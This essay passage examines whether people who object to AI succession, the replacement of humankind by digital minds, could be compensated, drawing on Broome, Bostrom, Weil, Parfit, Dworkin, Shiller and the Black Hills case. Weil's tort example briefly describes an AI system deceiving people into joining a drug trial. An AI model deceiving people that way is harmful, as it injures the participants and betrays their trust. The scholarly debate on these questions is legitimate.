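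Broome argues that officials can see that the price is wrong without knowing the victim's name, because they know that somebody will die and that this person would have refused every offer had they known they would be the victim. Pricing the risk is an ex ante valuation, which judges a project by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Broome prefers an ex post valuation, which judges it by what happens to each person. If AI succession ended humankind, the two valuations would give the same result, because everybody would die and would know this in advance.

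He does not conclude that a project that kills someone is always wrong. No number of roses could compensate a person for a major loss, he points out, but that doesn't show that every project causing such losses is bad. Roses are a poor measure of large losses, and money is a poor measure of death. A project that kills may still do enough good to be worthwhile, but compensation can't justify it. A successionist could accept all this and argue that the happiness of digital minds outweighs 8 billion deaths. That would give up premise 2 of the compensation argument, that some payment would make up for the dissenter's loss, and leave a case for killing people who get nothing in return.

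### Defending the price of a risk

Most economists kept pricing risks, and they have good reasons. People accept small dangers for money whenever they take a risky job or drive across town to a cheaper shop. The Regulatory Review's *The Long-Term Value of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020) defends the practice against a different critic, who thought it made safety look too valuable. It points out that officials value every other benefit of a policy by what people will pay, and asks whether they should also override the private decisions behind the figures. On this view, a roofer who takes extra pay and then falls took a risk he was entitled to take. Knowing that some roofer would fall doesn't mean that any of them chose badly.

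This is a good defence of the roofer's contract, but it depends on his having signed it. The dissenter has turned the bet down.

Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, think the trouble comes from adding up payments. To put numbers on their example, suppose two people own 100 each, value every extra unit of money equally, and get nothing from money if they die. A project would give each of them 30 but expose them to a 20% risk of death. Each would need 25 to accept the risk, because 0.8 × 125 = 100, so the project passes a benefit-cost test. Now suppose they learn that one of them faces a 40% risk and the other faces none. The one in danger needs about 67 and the other needs nothing. The average is about 33, more than the benefit of 30, so the project fails. Yet in both cases the project raises their average expected welfare from 100 to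 104.

Hammitt and Treich conclude that finding out who is in danger changes the total compensation but not how much good the project does. That is a fair answer to Broome if the aim is to do the most good on average, but it does not support the claim that nobody loses. The person with the 40% risk falls from 100 to 78, and even if the other person gave her the whole gain of 30, she would get back only to 96.

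Other defenders limit the use of the method. Linnerooth's *Murdering Statistical Lives* (1982) accepts it for small risks but not large ones, because money is worth less to people who may not live to spend it. Broome's *How to value a person's life* (2022) compares money to a measuring rod that keeps changing length. Broome recommends that governments compare people's wellbeing directly and consider fairness separately, since spreading a risk over many people is fairer than putting all of it on one.

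### Where payment runs out

A small model shows how the price of a risk can become infinite. Let the value of being alive with wealth w be

u(w) = w / (1 + w)

and let death be worth 0. More wealth always makes life better in this model, but u never reaches 1. Suppose the dissenter has $400,000, and measure wealth in units of $100,000, so that w = 4 and u = 0.8. If she faces a risk p of dying, the payment c that exactly offsets it solves

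(1 − p) × u(w + c) = u(w)

For w = 4, the solution is c = 4p / (0.2 − p).

| Risk of death | Payment that offsets it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 |
| 1% | about $21,000 |
| 10% | $400,000 |
| 15% | $1.2 million |
| 19% | $7.6 million |
| 19.9% | $79.6 million |
| 20% or more | No sum is enough |

At a 10% risk of death, she needs a payment of c = 4, which doubles her wealth, and at 15% she needs c = 12. At 20%, her life if she survived would have to be worth 1 to match the 0.8 it is worth now (0.8 × 1 = 0.8), and no amount of money can make it worth that much.

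These figures illustrate Broome's complaint. If 100,000 people like her each face a 1-in-100,000 risk, one of them can be expected to die, and $2 million compensates them all. If ten people each face a 10% risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but compensation costs $4 million. If five people each face a 20% risk, the expected number is again one, but no payment is enough.

The 20% limit exists because utility is bounded. The best life that money can buy is worth at most 1.25 times the dissenter's present one, so no payment can make up for losing a fifth or more of her chance of living. If she valued every dollar equally, as the people in Hammitt and Treich's example do, any risk short of certain death would have a price. She would accept a 50% risk of dying for $400,000 and a 99% risk for $39.6 million, which very few people would do. Linnerooth, following the economist Michael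 Jones-Lee, thinks there is probably some risk below certain death for which no payment would be enough. Nobody knows what that risk is, and it surely differs from person to person.

In this model, the limit is 1 / (1 + w), so it falls as people get richer. Someone with $9.9 million could not be compensated for a 1% risk. This is awkward for successionists who plan to make dissenters rich before asking them to accept a dangerous handover, because richer people have more to lose by dying.

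It also matters whether people face a risk separately or together. If 8 billion people each faced a separate 10% risk of death, about 800 million would die, and Broome could say that everyone knew this beforehand. If a handover carried a single 10% risk of killing everybody, there would be a 90% chance that nobody died and everyone kept the money. Broome's objection is weaker here, because nobody knows beforehand that anyone will die. But if the handover killed everybody, the payments would have compensated no one.

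### People who are dying anyway

A successionist can reply that the dissenter's life was never safe. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom uses this figure to argue that doing without superintelligence is also dangerous. By this reasoning, a dissenter who protects herself with a veto also lets people die whom AI might have saved, and she will still die eventually.

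Bostrom's simplest calculation uses the two lifespans that made uploading look like a good bet, 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. (The longer one assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's.) Launching superintelligence with a risk x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

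The calculation is about launching superintelligence, not about AI succession. People gain from the launch only if they live to receive the medicine. If succession ended humankind, the 1,400 would become 0, and the formula would count against succession at any level of risk. It could support a handover only if people needed one to get the medicine. Bostrom allows that treatments for ageing might come from more specialised AI, and in that case he thinks it could be best to wait considerably longer before launching superintelligence.

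The 97% figure also depends on valuing 1,400 years at 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that many people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, so some of his models give later years less weight. With the degree of caution he takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the break-even risk is still about 93%. If the dissenter instead values decades of life as she valued units of wealth in the earlier model, her 40 years are worth 0.8 and 1,400 years about 0.993, so she should refuse any risk above 19%. A person with either valuation would refuse the coin toss, so we can't tell from the refusal which is right.

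In a footnote, Bostrom says that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The formula would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, although it would leave 240 million survivors, unlike a failed launch.

Bostrom has answered that he meant only to show when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. That distinction may help a company that builds a risky medical AI, but it is less help to successionists who deliberately kill people who have refused.

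In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out consent and most of what people want apart from their own wellbeing. Haggstrom thinks requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which even he calls "a bit much". He would ask for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, so it would take a few billion dissenters to block a launch.

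### A grandfather and his granddaughter

Bostrom also points out that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. Suppose that launching now would carry a 30% risk of killing everyone, and that 20 years of safety research would cut the risk to 5%. A man of 80 will probably be dead by then, so an immediate launch gives him his only real chance of a long life. His granddaughter is 20 and will almost certainly live to 40, so she should prefer to wait. (He may want to wait for her sake, as Bostrom notes.)

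If they care only about their own survival, neither date is a Pareto improvement on the other. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch. But that weighting only settles whose loss matters more and does not compensate the loser. Nobody can compensate the granddaughter if the early launch goes wrong, or the grandfather if he dies while everyone waits. Broome's argument therefore applies to the people a veto might leave to die as well as to the dissenter.

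The law usually treats refusing to save someone very differently from killing them. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. Shimp was the only suitable donor the family had found, and his body would have replaced the marrow. The judge called his refusal morally indefensible but would not force him, and McFall died soon afterwards. If a court won't compel a marrow donation to save a life, it is hard to see how it could take a dissenter's life to extend her neighbours' lives.

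Shimp, however, was refusing to give up something of his own. A dissenter who stopped the grandfather from taking a drug that other people had made for him would be interfering with his life, so she couldn't appeal to Shimp's case. Her refusal is much easier to defend when successionists need her to give up her life, or her say over how humans are governed, than when they only want her to let others take a drug.

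### Choosing the baseline

Full compensation measures the dissenter's loss against the life she would otherwise have had. If successionists ended humankind tomorrow, and she would otherwise have lived for 40 years, she would lose 40 years. If an unstoppable asteroid was going to kill everyone in a week, she would lose a week. The fact that she would soon have died anyway makes her loss much smaller, but a payment after her death could not make up for even that week.

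The comparison is harder when the danger comes from AI itself. Suppose the dissenter had a 5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before companies began to race, that the race raised it to 60%, and that a handover would lower it to 30%. If the baseline is the middle of the race, the handover improves her chance of surviving from 40% to 70%, and successionists owe her nothing. But if the baseline is before the race, her chance of surviving has fallen from 95% to 70%. She has lost more than a quarter of that chance, which is too much for any payment to compensate in the earlier model.

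If courts always used the later baseline, a company could put everyone in danger and then take credit for reducing that danger. The earlier baseline therefore seems right for the companies that raced. But a government that had opposed the race and then arranged the handover as a rescue would have a good case for the later baseline, because it did not create the danger and nobody could return to the world before the race. So what the dissenter is owed can depend on who overrides her, even when her chances are the same.

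### When everyone dies together

After an ordinary killing, the survivors can support the victim's children, punish the killer and try to prevent the next one. After the end of humankind there would be no children to support, no court, and no human to pay compensation. Successionists could pay everyone beforehand, but the money would be worth only what people could enjoy in the time they had left. To be fully compensated, a dissenter who expected to live 40 more years would need a final year worth all 40 to her.

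A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. But the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes, up to human extinction, after which compensation would not be feasible. The company would be bankrupt, or no court would still be working. A company that risks such a catastrophe without wanting it therefore has too little reason to avoid it, because it would never have to pay for the harm.

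Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay after near misses instead. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages would be $10 million. Suppose a jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would have the company pay each victim another $20 million in punitive damages.

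These payments are meant to deter companies. They would hardly compensate the other people who were in danger, since $2 billion is only 25 cents for each person on Earth. A harm of $1 trillion is also far too low for extinction, at $125 a person. If each life counted as $10 million, close to the value US agencies use for small risks, a 0.2% risk of killing 8 billion people would be an expected harm of $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. No company could pay that, so punitive damages on that scale would run into the same problem of bankruptcy.

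Weil acknowledges other difficulties. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and juries would struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. The scheme also fails if near misses are unlikely, because a company might then cause a total disaster without first causing any smaller harm. It would be weaker still against a successionist who wanted humankind to end, since someone who succeeded would never have to pay damages.

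Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the required coverage increasing with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A developer that could not afford a policy or show that it could cover the risk itself could not release the system, so the rule would apply before anyone died. No insurer could cover human extinction. If the required policy had to cover that risk in full, the rule would therefore forbid the release, no matter how much the developer offered to pay.

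## The end of humankind as a loss to those who object

Successionists could end humankind without killing anyone, by making sure no more humans are born. Everyone now alive would live out a full life and could spend whatever successionists paid them. Whether any payment would compensate them depends on what they lose when no humans come after them.

### A thousand years without children

*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles (Parfit, 2017)* opens with a case in which people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died.

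If everyone chose to live for centuries longer and have no children, humankind would end with them. Someone who thinks most lives contain too much suffering might see nothing wrong with that. Neither would someone who believes that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one, since the people who chose would gain centuries of life and the people they never conceived would not exist to lose anything. Parfit thinks this belief is "deeply mistaken". He thinks it would probably be very much worse if there were no later generations, because of what they could achieve over the next million or billion years.

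Parfit's verdict helps a dissenter less than it seems to. If the loss is what successors could have achieved, a successionist can answer that AI systems would achieve at least as much. Nobody comes after the long-lived people in Parfit's case, but somebody would come after humans if the AIs are conscious, so the dissenter needs a reason to care that the successors are human.

Everyone in Parfit's case also agrees. Suppose instead that one woman refuses, but the treatment spreads through the air, so she gets the thousand years of life and the infertility anyway. If all she wanted was to raise a child, the extra centuries might be worth more to her than parenthood, though she could still complain that she never consented. But suppose she is 70, has grown-up children and never planned to have more, so the treatment doesn't stop her from having a child. She may still mind that her grandchildren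 will be among the last people, that her language will die with them, and that the temple she looks after will stand empty. A longer life would not undo any of these losses, and she would live to see more of them.

### Losses that concern the world

In an online discussion of AI succession, one commenter argues that no amount of wealth can make up for losses like these. In the commenter's example, Bob can't bear the destruction of Earth's ecosystems, and Bill can't bear the suffering of the animals in them. Separate territories wouldn't satisfy them either, and extra resources could even allow more of what they object to.

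A payment would give Bob a larger share of the world, but his preference is about what the world contains. Money can sometimes satisfy such a preference indirectly. If a mining company destroyed one wetland and paid Bob enough to restore ten, he might think the world had gained, and the payment would then make up for his loss. But there is only one humankind, and the woman could use her money to keep it going only if successionists let her, in which case it would not end. Premise 2 of the compensation argument, that some payment would make up for the dissenter's loss, therefore fails for her even though she is alive, healthy and rich.

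The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the loss would also spoil people's own lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living to a normal old age, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but the species is ending because humans have become infertile. He thinks most people in either situation would see less point in much of what they do. A cancer researcher whose work might take a century to pay off would wonder whom the cure was for, and someone planting an oak wood might not bother. He concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

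Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about how people would feel. Many people with a terminal illness keep working, and friendship and good food don't depend on future generations. Thousand-year lives would also soften the effect, since a medical researcher could treat living patients for centuries. But if Scheffler is even partly right, the compensation would lose some of its value as soon as successionists announced that humankind would end, because people would have a very long time to fill and fewer things that seemed worth doing.

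AI systems might provide the posterity that objectors would otherwise lose. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. A mathematician might be content with AI successors who used her theorems, but a midwife who had spent decades training younger midwives would find less comfort in them. The woman with the temple might accept AIs that kept up its rituals and believed in them, but not AIs that preserved it as a curiosity.

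### Whether other people's lives are her business

If wishes about other people's lives count as losses, almost anyone can block almost anything. Suppose a marriage between people of different religions is worth 100 to the couple, and 1,000 disapproving strangers would each need 1 in compensation to accept it. The marriage fails the Kaldor-Hicks test because the couple's gain of 100 is less than the strangers' total loss of 1,000. Under a rule that required full compensation, the couple would have to pay bigots for permission to marry, and if even one stranger refused every sum, they could never marry.

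The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to leave such wishes out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separates personal preferences, which are about what a person gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He objects that counting external preferences gives some people more than their fair weight. To add numbers to one of his examples, suppose 50 people want their town to build a theatre for their own use, 40 want a swimming pool for their own use, and 20 never swim but want the pool because they admire swimmers. If every preference counts, the pool wins by 60 to 50 because of the 20 people who won't use it. The unfairness is much worse when the external preference is contempt for a race. The economist John Harsanyi also came to favour excluding external preferences.

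On this view, a dissenter who wants there to be humans in the year 5000 is like the strangers who disapprove of the marriage. She could claim compensation for her own infertility, but not for other people having no descendants. This would greatly help successionists, because it excludes the part of her loss that cannot be priced.

Excluding external preferences would also remove much of what living successionists stand to gain. Someone who wants galaxies full of happy digital minds has an external preference too, and without such preferences the gains shrink to things like medicine, money and longer lives. Successionists can reply that the happiness of digital minds matters whether or not anyone wants it, but a dissenter can say the same about the survival of humankind. The two sides would then disagree about what is valuable, and no rule about compensation could settle that.

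Dworkin's proposal also concerns which preferences a government should count when it chooses a policy. It does not require people to have an acceptable motive for using their rights. Edith Macefield could have refused to sell her house because she disliked shopping centres. A woman may likewise refuse sterilisation for any reason, including her hopes for the year 5000.

Wanting descendants is harder to classify than wanting strangers not to marry. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines feeling sympathy for a sick stranger, hoping she recovers, and never hearing of her again. If she recovers, that hardly makes his own life go better. He contrasts this with a parent who tries to bring up children well, goes into exile, and never learns that their lives went badly because of mistakes in their upbringing. The parent's life plausibly went worse, because something the parent had worked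 for failed.

By that standard, wanting to raise a child is clearly about a person's own life. Wanting a people to continue can also be about one's own life, for someone who has spent forty years teaching its language. It probably isn't for someone who had never thought about posterity before being asked in a poll. Most parents are somewhere in between, since they raise their children partly for a future they expect those children to share with others.

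Even so, a preference central to someone's life gives her no right to other people's cooperation. A grandmother may have built her life around her family, but her daughter can decide not to have children and owes her nothing for it. If everyone else on Earth freely chose Parfit's long life, the woman who refused would lose the human future but could not say they had wronged her. She would have a much stronger complaint if successionists sterilised people who object, or took the land and food those people need to raise families.

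### The money for the Black Hills

For more than four decades, the Sioux have refused payment for the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, which they say were never for sale. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States promised them the "absolute and undisturbed use" of a reservation that included the hills. Any later treaty giving up part of the reservation needed the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. In 1874 an army expedition confirmed there was gold in the hills. Two years later, when the Sioux on the reservation depended on government food, Congress refused to pay for any more unless they gave up the land. Only 10% of the men signed an agreement to do so, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

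In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government's 1877 seizure of the Black Hills from the Sioux was a taking that required just compensation. The Court of Claims had awarded the land's 1877 market value of $17.1 million, plus 5% annual interest, in *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979). Simple interest over 103 years added about $88 million, for a total of about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the total to roughly $2.6 billion, about 25 times as much.

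The Sioux refused the award, about $105 million according to Fortune (2024), and the government invested it on their behalf. Nobody outside the tribes and the government knows what the fund is worth now. Nauman (2025) reports speculation that it has earned more than $1 billion in interest, while Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* gives a figure of more than $2 billion. In 2025 Frank Star Comes Out, president of the Oglala Sioux, opposed a CNN journalist's request for the balance, calling it an underhanded way to get the tribe to implicitly accept the award.

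The Sioux tribes kept refusing the money while the fund grew perhaps ten- or twentyfold. People holding out for a higher price would probably have taken it by now. Sioux leaders did name a price in 1875, when they would not sell for less than $70 million, about four times what the courts later decided the land had been worth. The government offered $6 million. The leaders' figure may have been a real reservation price, or a way of saying no, like the $250 million that Hurley and Daly reportedly wanted for their speakeasy. Miners were already trespassing on the land, so the leaders may also have expected to lose it whatever they said. In any case, a price from 1875 is weak evidence of what would satisfy the Sioux today.

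The tribes do have terms, but they want land rather than money. Star Comes Out told Nauman that they would be open to talks about settling their claims without selling their homelands. Rooney (2026) reports in *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned* that nine tribes have approved resolutions supporting legislation to return federal land in the Black Hills to them. Although the tribes will not take money for their land, a Lakota youth organisation has bought land next to Bear Butte, a sacred site.

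Tribal governments decided to refuse the money, and some of their members might prefer the cash. The Oglala warned in their reply to the government that publishing the balance would help individuals press for immediate payouts. Teaching American History describes the Sioux as some of the poorest people in the country, so refusing is costly. A world government that rejected every offer from successionists would also be refusing on behalf of people who wanted to accept.

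American law regards the award to the Sioux for the Black Hills as just compensation. It is not full compensation, because the Sioux refuse it, saying that money cannot replace the land. But the land is still there, and they may yet get some of it back. A dissenter who refused payment for the end of humankind would soon have nothing left to reclaim, unless someone had kept frozen embryos and the means to raise the children.

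### People who are never born

Ending human reproduction would also mean that later generations never exist. Nobody could compensate them for this, and on many views it would not wrong them.

Parfit uses the case of a woman called Clare to argue that an act can be wrong even if it is worse for no one. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills them at 40. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to 80. The first child could not complain about being born, because their life would be worth living and the only alternative was never to exist. Most people still think Clare should wait.

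This case concerns which of two people should exist, not whether there should be more people, so it doesn't help a dissenter argue on behalf of unborn humans. If she claims that happy humans ought to exist because their lives would be good, successionists can say the same of happy digital minds, and they expect vastly more of those. But if possible beings have no claim to exist, successionists lose most of the gain in premise 1. She is therefore better off arguing only on behalf of people who are already alive.

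Clare's case may even favour the successionist. If somebody will live in the future either way, it seems better for it to be those who would have better lives, and those might be AIs. But Parfit's explanation of why Clare should wait includes a condition that protects the dissenter. He says it is wrong to make things go much worse if another act would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw. Clare can wait two months without wronging anybody, whereas successionists would wrong a woman by sterilising her against her will. Someone could therefore agree with Parfit about Clare, and believe that AIs would have better lives, and still think it wrong to override the woman's dissent.

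### Replacement by choice

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* extends the reasoning about Clare to the whole species. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the lives of future generations for a small benefit to themselves, even if doing so changed who was born. Shiller argues that if they are right, it is hard to deny that we have a similar reason to make small sacrifices to improve future lives. He thinks that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use fewer resources, humankind should die out and leave the resources to them.

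Shiller says that his proposal does not justify forcing it on living people who object, and he does not claim that anyone should be barred from having natural children. He suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the one before, with artificial offspring to keep the last humans company. But suppose 99% of people stopped having children, while the other 1% had enough to replace themselves and passed on the wish to continue. The population would fall from 8 billion to 80 million and stay there. Humankind would therefore end voluntarily only if almost nobody objected, and then there would be hardly anyone to compensate.

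Shiller suspects that attachment to humankind is a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. Some of it may be, but a person can want her own people to continue without thinking that others matter less, just as someone can want Welsh to survive without believing it is better than Portuguese.

Most theories on which only welfare matters support replacing humans with happier digital minds. Suppose the resources that keep one human alive could support ten digital minds, each a hundred times happier. Replacing the human would raise both total and average welfare. It would also be an improvement under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off, because each digital mind would be better off than the human replaced. Repeating the swap would eventually leave no humans.

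Group prioritarianism avoids that result by giving extra weight to whole groups that are badly off. It first adds up the welfare of humans and the welfare of digital minds separately, and then combines the two totals:

value = g(welfare of humans) + g(welfare of digital minds)

Here g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root. Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and humans have x% of everything. With a square root, the value is

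√x + √(1,000 × (100 − x))

which is highest when x is about 0.1. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, the best human share would be about 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's split. If g were a logarithm instead, humans should get half of everything, however efficient the digital minds were.

With the square root, however, ending humankind lowers the value only from 316.4 to 316.2, a loss of about 0.05%. With the logarithm, it would be infinitely bad. The theory is therefore compatible with almost any view of how much the end of humankind matters, depending on the function chosen. The result also depends on treating humans and digital minds as two groups. If they formed a single group, replacing humans would again be an improvement. The theory's defenders reply that the groups that matter are those whose differences explain large gaps in welfare. This is reasonable, but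 people could still dispute whom to group together.

The theory protects the human population but gives the dissenter herself no special protection, because another equally happy human could replace her without lowering the value. Shiller's rule against force, by contrast, protects living people who object.

In practice the two positions could lead to similar worlds. Shiller accepts that people might keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, and even a thousandth of all resources would be enough for that. Such a community might also satisfy the woman who refused the long life, if it kept her language and her temple in use. A million people who kept having children would need almost none of the resources of a civilisation spread across galaxies. The woman has asked only that humankind continue, and successionists who say they could afford to pay her any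 sum would therefore have the resources to allow it.
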